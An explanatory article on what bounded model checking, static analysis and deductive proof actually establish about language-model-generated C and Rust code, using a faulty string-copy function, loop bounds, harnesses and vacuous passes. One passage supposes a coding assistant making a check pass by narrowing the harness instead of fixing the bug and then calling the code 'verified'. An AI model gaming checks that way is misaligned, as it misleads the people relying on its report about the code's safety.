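# What Bounded and Partial Verification Establishes About Model-Generated Code

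## What does a tool check when it reports that generated code is verified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, for instance that it never writes outside its own memory. In testing, a programmer runs the program on some inputs and checks the results, but can usually try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026) calculates that exhaustively testing a function of two 32-bit integers would take about 600 years at a billionth of a second per run. A verifier treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and covers all their possible values at once.

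Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Model Checking* that language models now write operating systems, compilers and drivers, and that the developers who deploy this code rarely understand every function in it. That makes an automatic checker attractive. In an interview with Junges (*CBMC*, 2025), Michael Tautschnig, a developer of the C checker CBMC, described such tools as a quality-assurance layer to run over model-written code.

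A tool labels code "verified" when its checker finds nothing wrong. The label means that a particular property holds in executions up to some length, for the inputs that the check admits, given a simplified model of everything around the code and assuming that the tools themselves are correct.

### A string copy that writes one byte too far

Suppose someone asks a model for a C function that copies a string into a 32-byte buffer and cuts off whatever does not fit. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, the terminator, so the buffer has room for 31 characters and the terminator. The model returns this:

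```c
void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src)
{
    int i = 0;
    while (i < 32 && src[i] != '\0') {
        dst[i] = src[i];
        i++;
    }
    dst[i] = '\0';
}
```

The code works on strings shorter than 32 characters. On longer strings, or those of exactly 32 characters, the loop stops with `i` equal to 32, so the last line writes the terminator to `dst[32]`, one byte past the end. Even a test with a long string might miss this because, as Bühler and colleagues point out, a program with a buffer overflow can appear to work in testing and then fail after deployment.

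To check the function with CBMC, a programmer writes a harness, which is a small program that sets up inputs, calls the code under check and states what must hold:

```c
int main(void)
{
    char dst[32];
    char src[40];       /* deliberately uninitialised */
    src[39] = '\0';     /* so src is a string of at most 39 characters */
    copy_name(dst, src);
}
```

The code deliberately leaves `src` uninitialised, which would be a mistake in an ordinary program. According to the CProver manual's *Nondeterminism*, CBMC lets an uninitialised local variable take any value, so this one call represents calls with every possible string of up to 39 characters.

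The harness contains no assertion (a condition that must be true when execution reaches it), because CBMC can supply the relevant one. For each access through a pointer, according to CBMC's *memory bounds checking*, the tool generates the condition that the pointer's offset lies within the object it points to. For the last line of `copy_name` that means 0 ≤ `i` < 32. With pointer checks on and a bound that leaves room for 32 loop iterations, the condition fails, and the result takes this form:

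```
dereference failure: pointer outside object bounds in dst[(signed long int)i]: FAILURE
```

CBMC can also print a counterexample, a step-by-step trace from the start of `main` to the failure, with the input values that cause it. Here the trace would show a `src` whose first 32 bytes are all nonzero, and `i` at 32 at the final write. A programmer can turn the input values into a test.

### The query behind the answer

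The method is bounded model checking, which dates from 1999. It turns all executions of a program up to a set length into one logical formula and passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The checker replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body (the unwinding bound), and usually adds an unwinding assertion, a check that fails if some execution would need more copies. It gives every assignment a fresh variable, so that `i` becomes i₀, i₁, i₂, and it turns every branch into a condition on the equations that depend on it. This produces a long list of equations that any execution within the bound has to satisfy. Daniel Kroening, another of CBMC's developers, told Junges that an addition inside a loop unrolled k times puts k copies of a 32-bit adder circuit into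 the formula.

To those equations the checker adds the claim that something goes wrong. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the query as

$$E_{b,M}(\tau) \wedge \neg P(\tau)$$

where τ is an execution, E says that τ is a possible execution under the bounds b and the environment model M, and P is the property. In words: is there an execution, among those in the model, that breaks P?

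For the string copy the query shrinks to a line that can be solved by hand. Let n be the length of the source string. The harness allows 0 ≤ n ≤ 39, the loop leaves `i` at the smaller of n and 32, and the final write goes wrong if `i` is 32 or more:

$$0 \le n \le 39 \;\wedge\; i = \min(n, 32) \;\wedge\; i \ge 32$$

Setting n to 32 makes all three parts true, so this assignment is the counterexample. A counterexample shows a violation in the model and usually in the program, but not always, because a harness may allow inputs that no real caller supplies.

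Changing `i < 32` to `i < 31` repairs the function. The middle part becomes i = min(n, 31), no value of n satisfies the query, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This result is a proof that covers every execution E describes, not just a sample. The solver also returns "unsatisfiable", again correctly, if the loop is left faulty but the harness admits only strings of up to 31 characters.

The third possible outcome is that the check ends without an answer. When Kolyakov and colleagues reran 2,005 such checks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects, 54 exceeded the limits on time or memory. A run that exceeds these limits does not establish whether the property holds.

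### Five conditions in one word

Of the conditions behind a pass, only P and b appear explicitly in the formula. The environment model M and the inputs that the harness allows are part of E, so a reader of the result will not see them. The trusted base, meaning everything the result depends on that the tool does not check, does not appear in the formula.

Some of the property being checked comes from the tool's settings. CBMC checks assertions that a programmer writes and others that it generates itself, and the set it generates has changed over time. Pointer, array-bounds and signed-overflow checks are on by default from version 6.0 onwards, according to Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc*, but the check for memory leaks still needs a flag. If an earlier version is run on the harness above without any flags, it doesn't check the bad write, and the run succeeds.

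Whoever sets up a check chooses its bounds, its inputs and any models that replace functions. In the collection of Kolyakov and colleagues, 54% of the checks had explicit loop bounds set by the programmer, with a median of just two for the largest bound. Preconditions restricted the inputs in 63% of the checks. These preconditions are assumptions, so the check excludes every execution that does not meet them. At least one function was replaced with a model of its behaviour in 31.2% of the checks. Only 5.2% of the collection carried signs of AI assistance, so these figures describe how people use the tools, and language models may well set up checks differently.

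A verification result can depend on how the tool models the program's environment. CBMC's *Property checking* gives the example of a short program that requests memory from the library function `malloc` and writes to it. The program passes if the model of `malloc` always succeeds, but fails if the model may return a null pointer, as the real `malloc` may when memory runs out.

The trusted base includes the verifier, its solver, and the compiler that builds the shipped program. For example, Kani, a checker for Rust, uses the front half of the Rust compiler but then emits a program in CBMC's format instead of machine code. Kani would therefore not detect a fault in the last stage of compilation, because it does not check the machine code that customers run.

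A pass for the repaired `copy_name` means roughly that no pointer access leaves its object in runs of up to 32 loop iterations, for source strings of at most 39 characters and a destination of exactly 32 bytes, on the processor type that CBMC modelled. This assumes that CBMC, its solver and the compiler are all correct. The check doesn't require the function to copy anything, so a function with an empty body would also pass.

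### Three families of tools, and the word "sound"

CBMC, which began at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known bounded model checker for C. ESBMC was built from the same code and first appeared in 2009. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes how the tool's developers replaced nearly all of that code so that its formulas represent integers, arrays and floating-point numbers directly instead of reducing everything to true-or-false variables. Kani, from Amazon Web Services, uses CBMC as its engine. According to CBMC's manual page, a pass means that the assertion "cannot be violated within a given number of loop iterations". ESBMC and Kani can also prove things beyond the bound, ESBMC through a form of mathematical induction and Kani through extra annotations on loops and functions, so a reader cannot tell from the tool's name alone whether a proof was bounded.

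Eva, a sound static analyser that runs as a plug-in for the C analysis platform Frama-C, computes a set of possible values for every variable at each point in the program. These sets are deliberately too large rather than too small. If the set for a divisor contains zero, Eva raises an alarm, even though the divisor may never be zero in practice. If Eva raises no alarm, the divisor cannot be zero. For the faulty string copy, the set for `i` at the last write would have to include 32, so Eva would raise an alarm. The analysis does not bound loops, so its conclusion holds for executions of any length. However, it produces false alarms, which somebody has to sort out by hand. The other conditions also still apply. Bühler and colleagues warn that the analysis can be meaningless if, for example, the code's headers come from a 32-bit compiler while Eva assumes a 64-bit machine.

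Vendors and researchers use "sound" loosely. The Frama-C project says that sound analysers "never remain silent when a bug might happen". NIST, the US standards institute, requires that every finding be correct, where a finding is a definite report that some place in the code has a given weakness or that it does not. Under either definition, when a sound tool reports no errors, that report is correct for the errors it looks for and the executions it models. NIST tested tools against its definition, and a single incorrect finding disqualified a tool. Astrée and Frama-C with Eva both met the criteria, and NIST also found thousands of mistakes in its own list of known errors in the test programs. Bounded model checking can be sound in this sense too, but a report of no errors then covers executions only up to the bound.

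Deductive verifiers require more input and can prove more. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, SPARK is a subset of the Ada language, Verus works on Rust, and Lean is a general theorem prover into which other tools can translate Rust code. The programmer (or a model) writes a contract for each function, with a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that must hold when the function returns. Loops typically need an invariant, a statement that is true before the first iteration and after each one. A tool such as WP, Frama-C's deductive plug-in, turns all this into formulas and sends them to solvers, which prove up to 98% of them automatically in real case studies.

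For `copy_name`, the postcondition would require `dst` to hold the first 31 characters of `src`, or all of them if there are fewer, followed by a terminator. A natural invariant is that `i` lies between 0 and 32. After the loop, `i` may be 32, but the final write needs it to be less, so the proof for source strings of any length fails. The empty function also fails because it does not meet the postcondition. The property being checked is functional correctness, which means that the program computes what its specification requires. A deductive proof of this property does not show that the specification itself is correct or complete.

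### Code that arrives without a specification

Generated code usually comes with no specification to check it against. In the string-copy example, the memory property didn't have to be specified because C forbids writing outside an object, but the requirement to cut the string at 31 characters appeared only in the English request. Sun and colleagues report that model-written code often lacks properties and contracts, and that models tend to leave safety conditions implicit. For example, a helper function may omit its length check and be safe only because every existing caller happens to pass enough data.

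Models increasingly write the missing conditions as well as the code. Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent, in which language-model agents propose the contracts, the bounds and the choice of checks, and a bounded model checker tests the code against them. One of their examples is a helper, adapted from an AI-generated operating system, that reads four bytes through a pointer. The agent first proposes that the pointer must not be null. The checker finds a counterexample in which the pointer is valid but fewer than four bytes follow it. The agent then tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the function passes with its code unchanged.

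That can be the right repair if the callers guarantee four bytes, and BMC-Agent must establish that guarantee for the callers it can see before it accepts the change. A coding assistant told only to make the check pass doesn't have to do this. It can fix the loop in `copy_name` or shorten the string in the harness.

Deriving the specification from the code is also risky. Sun and colleagues warn that a contract inferred from a function's body alone can record a programming error as intended behaviour. People make the same mistake. In Hifitime, a Rust library for timekeeping, Delmas and colleagues found a sign error that an existing test required in order to pass, because the test's author had taken the expected value from the program's output. A postcondition derived from the documented data format exposed the error.

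An AI coding assistant drafted the Hifitime contracts, and Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust such drafts, because Kani checks each one against the implementation. The evidence for this is limited. Kani stopped three of the assistant's contracts, but two of those timed out and one failed to compile. The dangerous case is a contract that misstates the purpose of the code and still passes, and none of the three was of that kind. Delmas and colleagues concede that an incorrect or empty contract may pass without catching a bug. A human researcher reviewed the drafts in that project, but there may be no such reviewer when the same model writes the code and the harness and then describes the code as "verified" in its closing summary.

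BMC-Agent records code as "verified clean" only relative to the specification, assumptions and abstractions used in the query. If the checker reports success but had no conditions to check, BMC-Agent records the result as inconclusive.

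## What does a proof up to a loop bound say about longer executions?

The repaired `copy_name` passed the check for runs of up to 32 loop iterations. By itself, this doesn't establish anything about a run of 33. Whether the check would have revealed such a run, if one is possible, depends on one line that the checker adds after its last copy of the loop body.

In the unrolled program, as the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* shows, each copy of the loop body sits inside an `if` that repeats the loop condition, and also inside the copy before it. A run therefore reaches the third copy only by way of the first two. With two copies, the faulty `copy_name` becomes:

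```c
int i = 0;
if (i < 32 && src[i] != '\0') {
    dst[i] = src[i];  i++;
    if (i < 32 && src[i] != '\0') {
        dst[i] = src[i];  i++;
        /* the added line goes here */
    }
}
dst[i] = '\0';
```

For a string of three or more characters, the original loop would start another iteration at the marked place. The checker can add an assumption there that the loop condition is false, which removes every longer run from the formula without reporting it. Alternatively, it can add an unwinding assertion, which fails if such a run exists.

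The assumption can hide a failure that occurs in every full execution. One program in the manual loops 10,000 times and then reaches `assert(0)`, which always fails. With a small bound, no analyzed run finishes the loop, so none reaches the assertion and the program passes. CBMC's `--partial-loops` option lets a run leave the loop early, as if the condition had become false. This exposes the failure, but the option can also produce counterexamples that don't match any real execution.

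### The string copy at several bounds

The harness admits strings of up to 39 characters, and the bad write comes only after the faulty loop's 32nd iteration. Working through the code by hand gives these results:

| Version | Iterations allowed | Unwinding assertions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | Off | Pass |
| Faulty | 20 | On | Unwinding assertion fails |
| Faulty | 31 | Off | Pass |
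| Faulty | 32 | On | Pointer check fails at `dst[32]` |
| Repaired | 31 | On | Pass |

With 20 iterations and no unwinding assertion, the formula covers only strings of up to 20 characters, so the terminator lands at `dst[20]` or earlier. Even 31 iterations are one too few to expose the bug. With the assertion on and the bound still at 20, a string of 21 characters makes the assertion fail. That failure shows only that the bound is too low; the repaired function would fail too. After 32 iterations, the condition `i < 32` is false for every string, so the unwinding assertion holds and the pointer check finds the overflow.

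The repaired loop stops when `i` reaches 31, whatever the string contains. With 31 copies of the loop body, its unwinding assertion holds, which shows that the loop always ends within 31 iterations. The bounded proof therefore covers every possible number of iterations.

Which executions a pass covers therefore depends on the unwinding assertions. If they all hold, the result covers every execution that the harness allows. If an unwinding assertion fails but the other checks pass, those checks hold only up to the bound. If the unwinding assertions were turned off, a reader cannot tell whether the pass is a complete proof or resembles the first row of the table.

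### Defaults, and how the tools count

The manual's page on unwinding, last modified in February 2026, is out of date because it still describes unwinding assertions as an option that the user turns on. According to CBMC's changelog, version 6.0.0 turned on the default checks and added a `--no-unwinding-assertions` flag. ManKier's copy of CBMC's manual page lists unwinding assertions among the standard checks, all of which `--no-standard-checks` turns off. The meaning of a log that shows only `--unwind` and a number therefore depends on the CBMC version. CBMC prints a warning when someone sets a bound without the assertions, a combination that the CProver manual lists as unsound by design.

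The `--unwind` number is easy to misread. CBMC counts how often the program jumps back to the top of the loop, and a loop of 100 iterations needs a limit of 101. According to a training page, CBMC's *Loop unwinding*, `--unwind 11` likewise unrolls a loop 10 times. Teaching material is inconsistent, though. A lecture slide, DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm*, shows three copies of the loop body for `--unwind 3`, and the manual's own diagram shows five for a bound of five. By CBMC's count, the 32 iterations in the table require `--unwind 33`. Someone who types 32 because the buffer has 32 bytes will miss the overflow if the assertions are off.

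The programmer often doesn't have to choose a bound. CBMC can work it out for a loop with a constant limit, even one that may stop early, like the loop in `copy_name`. If the limit is an unknown input, CBMC keeps unrolling until it runs out of resources or the index wraps around, so the programmer has to set a bound.

Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* recommends starting with a reasonable guess and raising it until the unwinding failure goes away, which makes the counting convention matter less. ESBMC's *verification algorithms* describes an incremental mode that automates this search by trying one bound after another, up to 50 by default. At each bound, it looks for a violation while ignoring longer runs, then checks whether every loop has finished. On the string copy, it would find the overflow or complete the proof well before 50. On a correct loop that needs 60 iterations, it would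 reach the default limit without a proof.

### A bound on the data

Unwinding assertions cover only the executions that the harness admits. If a harness creates arrays of at most ten elements, a loop over the array finishes within ten iterations and the assertion holds, but the check does not cover an array of eleven. Kani's documentation recommends capping the input this way, and suggests lowering the cap if verification takes too long. A lower cap can turn a timeout into a pass with no unwinding failure, but the result then covers fewer inputs.

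Language models set these caps too. In *HarnessLLM*, Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 294 Kani harnesses for nine existing Rust libraries. One of the functions decodes text two bytes at a time, and the model limited its input to fewer than ten bytes. The researchers ran Kani with a bound of 10 and the unwinding checks off. Kani found a real bug in which the function reads past the end of the data when a single byte is left over.

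This set-up is sensible for finding bugs, because a counterexample found within the bound is valid regardless of what longer executions do. A pass from the same command would be much weaker evidence, because it would cover only inputs of at most nine bytes and runs that stay within the loop bound. Turning the unwinding checks back on would show whether the loop bound had excluded any runs, but inputs would still be limited to nine bytes.

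### Completeness thresholds

The `copy_name` harness also caps its data at 39 characters, but this cap is harmless because neither version of the function reads past the 32nd character. The loop takes the same number of steps and writes to the same places for strings of 32, 39 or 4,000 characters. A check that includes one length of 32 or more therefore also covers memory safety for all longer strings.

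Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, turn this kind of reasoning into a definition. They write {A} c {B} for the claim that program c, started in a state that satisfies A, has no runtime error and satisfies B if it ends. Let x be an input with possible values X. A subset Q of X is a completeness threshold for x if

$$\bigl(\forall x \in Q.\ \{A\}\,c\,\{B\}\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(\forall x \in X.\ \{A\}\,c\,\{B\}\bigr)$$

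In words, if the claim holds for the inputs in Q, it holds for all of them.

Their main example is a loop over an array `a` of size s. The index i runs from L to s − R inclusive, and each iteration reads `a[i+Z]`, where L, R and Z are constants. The threshold follows in a few steps:

1. The loop runs only if L ≤ s − R, which means s ≥ L + R. Smaller arrays are safe because nothing happens.
2. When the loop does run, the lowest index it reads is L + Z and the highest is s − R + Z.
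3. The lowest is out of bounds if L + Z < 0. The highest is out of bounds if s − R + Z ≥ s, which simplifies to Z ≥ R.
4. The size s has dropped out of both conditions, so any one size of at least L + R gives the answer for every size.

If L = 0, R = 2 and Z = 2, the loop reads `a[i+2]` for i from 0 to s − 2. The loop doesn't run for sizes 0 and 1, so a check limited to those sizes passes, with every unwinding assertion satisfied. At size 2, which is exactly the threshold the formula gives, the loop reads `a[2]`, one past the end, and the same fault occurs for every larger array.

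A threshold can also show where a larger bound is unnecessary. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, a companion abstract by Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), considers a program that sorts an array and also processes an unrelated list. With suitable constants, checking an array of size 2 is enough. They suggest that the time saved might allow checking lists of up to 15 elements instead of 10. The result for the whole program is still bounded, because nobody has derived a threshold for the list.

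The method is not yet general. Reinhard and colleagues simplified the formulas by hand and considered only memory safety in programs that traverse arrays without allocating or freeing memory. For most code, no such derivation supports the claim that a bound is "large enough".

### Induction and loop invariants

A second way past the bound is k-induction, which proves that a property P holds after any number of iterations. The base case checks P in the first k states of every run, as bounded model checking does. The step starts from an arbitrary state and shows that if P holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one:

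$$P(s_j) \wedge \dots \wedge P(s_{j+k-1}) \wedge T(s_j, s_{j+1}) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{j+k-1}, s_{j+k}) \;\Rightarrow\; P(s_{j+k})$$

Here T(s, s′) means that one iteration leads from s to s′.

For the repaired string copy, k = 1 is enough. Let P be the statement that `i` lies between 0 and 31 at the top of the loop. In the base case, `i` is 0, so P holds. For the step, suppose P holds and the loop runs again. Then `i` is less than 31, so after the increment it is at most 31. When the loop ends, `i` is at most 31 and the terminator fits. The faulty version fails the step, because an `i` of 31 passes the test `i < 32` and is incremented to 32.

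A larger k can help when P alone does not constrain the state enough. Consider a loop whose body is `a = b; b = 0;`, with both variables starting at zero, and let P be the claim that `a` is zero. With k = 1 the inductive step fails, because the solver may start from a state in which `a` is 0 and `b` is 7. No real run reaches that state, so the failure does not indicate a bug. With k = 2 the solver must start one iteration earlier. That iteration sets `b` to zero, so `a` is zero after the next one and the proof succeeds.

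A property that passes both parts with k = 1 is an inductive loop invariant. The checker can then replace the loop with a jump to an arbitrary state in which the invariant holds and the loop condition is false. Kani supports this with loop contracts. One example in its documentation counts a 64-bit number down to 1, which could take about 18 quintillion iterations. That is too many to unroll, but the invariant "x is at least 1" is enough to prove that x equals 1 when the loop stops, because the false loop condition means x is also at most 1.

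Finding the invariant is the difficult part, but a language model can suggest candidates. In *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*, Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for invariants and passed them to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. One of their programs starts with `i` and `j` at zero and repeats `i = i + 1; j = j + i;` while `i <= n`. The assertion after the loop is that `i + j + k` exceeds `2 * n`, where `k` and `n` are not negative. The model proposed `i >= 0` and `j >= i`. Vampire may fail to prove `j >= i` at first, but can succeed once it has proved `i >= 0`. When the loop ends, `i > n` and `j >= i`, so the assertion holds.

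Users do not have to trust the model, because ESBMC discards any candidate invariant that Vampire cannot prove. A true but weak invariant admits states that the real loop never reaches, so it can cause a false alarm but not a false pass.

Pirzada and colleagues tested the method on 133 small programs, each with one loop and at most 53 lines. ESBMC proved 16 of them with ordinary bounded checking and 46 with k-induction. With the model's invariants, it proved 101 in at least one of six settings and 79 in the best single setting. SeaHorn, a verifier that used no language model, proved 115. The experiment shows that a prover can safely filter a model's guesses. Its counts are weak evidence of what today's models could do, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

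### The price of a larger bound

Each extra copy of a loop body enlarges the formula, and nested loops multiply the copies. Frânculescu's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC* (2026), measures the effect on a bubble sort, which has one loop inside another. Raising the bound from 20 to 100 increased CBMC's running time from 0.84 to 32.58 seconds and its memory use from 142 megabytes to 3.4 gigabytes. The formula grew from about 320,000 variables to nearly 7 million. On a binary search, which has a single loop, the same change increased the running time only from 0.09 to 0.51 seconds.

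In *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026) study tools that compare two versions of a program, for instance before and after a language model has refactored it. They note that even loop bounds below five can be infeasible for such checks. In their main example, an edit to the inner of two nested loops makes the program skip every element after the first two. The checker finds no difference between the versions until it unrolls the inner loop three times.

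If two nested loops share a bound of three, unrolling them produces nine copies of the inner body. Three copies are enough to expose a bug that needs three passes through the inner loop but only one through the outer loop. Jelvani and colleagues therefore give each loop its own bound and search the combinations automatically. This increased coverage on a set of compiler test programs, but it helped in only a few cases on SQLite and an audio encoder, and not at all on two compression programs.

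### Contracts checked up to a bound

If a program calls a function ten times, the solver receives ten copies of that function's unrolled loop. Function contracts avoid this repetition. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds them to ESBMC, with verification split into two phases. The first phase checks the function once. It assumes the precondition, runs the body with its loops unrolled, asserts the postcondition, and checks that the function has changed only the variables listed in its contract. The second phase replaces each call with a loop-free stub that asserts the precondition, gives the listed variables arbitrary values, and assumes the postcondition.

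How much time a contract saves depends on how often the program calls the function and how long the function's body takes to check. In one test, checking ten calls to a function that adds up ten array elements took 42 seconds without a contract and 1.8 seconds with one. For a single call, the contract made the check about three times slower. The largest test used code from ML-KEM, an encryption standard whose polynomials have 256 coefficients. Checking the calling function together with everything it calls took CBMC 599.7 seconds, and ESBMC did not finish in 600. With contracts, CBMC took 239.9 seconds and ESBMC 104.8. Because the standard fixes the number of coefficients, unwinding assertions can hold at a bound of 256, in which case the bound excludes no executions.

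Wang and colleagues also argue that if the first phase succeeds at bound b, replacing calls with contract-based stubs still exposes every counterexample that whole-program checking would find at b. A stub may return any value the postcondition allows, including the real function's result, so it can reproduce any failure that result causes in the caller. A vague postcondition also allows results that the real function never produces, and these can cause false alarms.

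This guarantee is relative to b, so both methods can miss the same bug. Suppose someone gives the faulty `copy_name` a postcondition that `dst` contains a terminator, and checks it at 20 iterations with unwinding assertions off. The check passes, and a check of a caller then assumes the postcondition even for a 35-character string. The caller's check contains no copying loop, so no unwinding assertion there can reveal the gap, and a reader has to look at how the contract itself was checked.

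Wang and colleagues machine-checked the main steps of the supporting proof in Lean, but combined them into the final guarantee on paper. In the Lean model, a program state is a set of named integers and an error flag, and a function is any mathematical mapping from one state to another. The model does not cover loops, C's memory, the translation into a formula, or the C++ code that implements the method in ESBMC.

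ESBMC's check on what a function changes does not cover heap memory or global pointers. A function that adds a node to a linked list could therefore change memory that its contract doesn't list and still pass. ESBMC would then wrongly treat that memory as unchanged when checking the caller. CBMC checks each write separately and covers these cases.

To test the implementation, Wang and colleagues planted faults in a small example. Whole-program checking detected two of the faulty versions, and checking with contracts detected the same two. That agrees with the guarantee, but two cases are little evidence about the tool as a whole.

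### Do most bugs show up in small cases?

People who accept a low bound usually assume that a bug will appear on a small input. Reinhard and colleagues call this an intuition without any formal guarantee and warn that it can give a false sense of correctness.

Some of the bugs above support the idea. The Rust text decoder fails on a single byte, and the array traversal fails at size 2. The edit that Jelvani and colleagues describe needs three iterations to fail. That is still a small number, but a bound of two, the median that Kolyakov and colleagues found, would miss the bug. The string copy has an ordinary off-by-one error, but exposing it takes 32 iterations.

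These cases differ because of the constants in their code. The string copy fails at 32 characters because its buffer has 32 bytes. With a four-byte buffer and a loop limit of four, the same mistake would appear at four characters. In the array traversal, the constants L and R set the threshold. The sorting program of Reinhard and colleagues runs its array code only if the array has more than B elements, so a check limited to arrays of B or fewer elements cannot find even a simple fault in that code.

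The small-case argument is therefore more convincing when the harness can shrink constants such as buffer sizes along with the input. If the buffer size is a parameter, a programmer can check the code with a four-byte buffer and strings of up to six characters, and the faulty copy will fail at a low bound. If the size is fixed at 32, as in the code the model returned, a bound below 32 cannot reach the error.

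## What does checking a function through a harness say about the whole program?

Every check of `copy_name` so far has started in the `main` function of a harness. The formula described only the harness and the function, not the product that would call the function. Kani works this way by design. Delmas and colleagues note that it verifies one harness at a time and does not analyse the whole program. A pass is therefore a proof about the harness. *Proof assumptions*, a page in CBMC's training guide, gives the example of a harness that models a network packet as a buffer of at most 1,024 bytes. If CBMC finds no error, it has proved the function memory-safe only for packets up to that size.

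A result about a harness H carries over to a program P only under a condition, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, spell out. They define an error state e as a place in the code together with a condition on the variables there, such as the last line of `copy_name` with `i` at 32 or more. The condition is then

$$e \text{ reachable in } P \;\Rightarrow\; e \text{ reachable in } H$$

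A harness H is faithful to the program P if every error that can happen in P can also happen in H. If the tool shows that an error e cannot happen in a faithful harness, then e cannot happen in P either.

A harness may include executions that the program never performs. For instance, a harness that calls `copy_name` directly skips any length check in the real callers, which can cause a false alarm but cannot hide an error. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) requires a harness to cover at least all the inputs, program states and behaviours of called functions that can occur in the real system. It also requires the harness to be precise enough for the verifier to reach an answer. These requirements can conflict, because the usual way to remove a false alarm is to exclude some executions, and one of them may contain a real error.

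### How a harness can lose an error

The simplest way is an assumption that excludes the bad inputs. This harness for the faulty `copy_name` differs from the original in how it ends the source string:

```c
int main(void)
{
    char dst[32];
    char src[40];
    int n;                               /* any value */
    __CPROVER_assume(0 <= n && n < 32);
    src[n] = '\0';                       /* fewer than 32 characters */
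    copy_name(dst, src);
}
```

The faulty function passes. The loop now ends after at most 31 iterations, so the unwinding assertion also holds when the bound allows 31. The assumption looks reasonable, since the buffer has 32 bytes and most names are short. The pass is meaningful if every caller enforces the limit, but otherwise the harness excludes exactly the executions that fail.

Some of a harness's assumptions are not written as `assume` statements. Here `dst` always has 32 bytes, so the harness cannot show that even the repaired function overflows a 16-byte destination. CBMC's training guide describes a less visible case, in which a harness creates a record with a size field and then allocates a buffer of exactly that size. This assumes that the size field is correct. An attacker can send a packet whose header gives a length of 500 bytes when only 20 follow, but no execution of the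 harness includes such a packet.

The result also depends on the starting state. In an example from CBMC's *Proof harnesses*, a function increments a global counter and adds it to its argument. The counter starts at zero, so the first call returns the argument plus one and the second returns the argument plus two. A harness that makes a single call from the initial state would confirm only the first result. Giving the counter an arbitrary starting value exposes the difference.

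A harness can also make execution skip the relevant code. Li and colleagues describe one that a language model wrote for a Linux driver. The driver transfers data through a callback, a function whose address it keeps in a data structure, and the model set that address to null. When the callback is null, the driver skips the transfer and uses a fallback routine. The analysis therefore finished without entering the code the harness was supposed to test.

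### Passes that prove nothing

If the assumptions contradict each other, no execution is left to check. The checker searches for an execution that fits the model and breaks the property, E ∧ ¬P. If one assumption is that n is above 32 and another is that it is below 32, nothing satisfies E, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" whatever P is. This success is vacuous, meaning that the tool examined no relevant execution or no meaningful property. Certora's *Vacuity*, documentation for a verifier of blockchain programs, describes a rule that requires x > y and y > x, and then asserts `false`. The verifier reports this rule as verified under the default settings.

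Contradictions in real harnesses are harder to spot. Kolyakov and colleagues found this one in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level hardware access (names shortened):

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;    // A and B differ
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

An address cannot equal both A and B, so at least one inequality holds and `p` is always true. In the proof for non-panicking behaviour, `panic_mode` is false. The assumption then requires true to equal false, which excludes every address. The programmer presumably meant `&&`.

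A contradiction may also appear only for particular arguments. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) give a search function a contract under which the returned index lies strictly between `beg` and `end`. No whole number lies between 0 and 1, so after a call with those arguments the verifier Dafny can prove anything, including that an element of the list 42, 43 equals 45.

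The executions can be fine and the property empty. Kolyakov and colleagues found the following assertion in s2n-tls, an encryption library in C. It is meant to compare a stored number with the value built from a high byte and a low byte:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

In C, `==` binds more tightly than `|`, so the compiler parses this as `(hi << 8) | (lo == *dest)`. Suppose the bytes are 0x12 and 0x34 and the function stores 0 instead of 0x1234. The comparison gives 0 and the left side gives 0x1200, so the result is nonzero, which C counts as true, and the assertion passes. The assertion tests the stored value only when the high byte is zero. Adding parentheses around `(hi << 8) | lo` fixes it.

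### Probes and coverage reports

To test for an empty proof, a programmer can add `assert(false)` after the call and run the check again. This assertion fails whenever execution reaches it, so the new run should fail. If it passes, no execution reaches the assertion, which indicates either contradictory conditions or dead code. Tomb and Joshi report that several verifiers, including Frama-C, offer this technique under the name "smoke testing".

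A coverage report shows which parts of the program can be reached through the harness. According to CBMC's *Coverage checking*, the tool divides the program into blocks of straight-line code, and for each block the solver looks for an input and path that reach it. Unexpectedly low coverage usually means the harness is too restrictive. The report needs a separate run because CBMC cannot combine it with unwinding assertions, and that run can take longer than the verification check.

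Working through four harnesses for the faulty `copy_name` by hand shows what each method detects:

| Strings the harness allows | Memory check | `assert(false)` after the call | Lines of `copy_name` reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 39 characters | Fails | Fails, as it should | All |
| Fewer than 32 characters | Passes | Fails, as it should | All |
| Only the empty string | Passes | Fails, as it should | All except the loop body |
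| None (contradictory assumptions) | Passes | Passes | None |

The probe detects only the contradictory harness. The coverage report also detects the harness that tries only the empty string. Neither detects the assumption that strings have fewer than 32 characters, because a short string reaches every line of the function. A line counts as covered once any execution reaches it, but the overflow depends on the value of `i` at a line nearly every test would reach.

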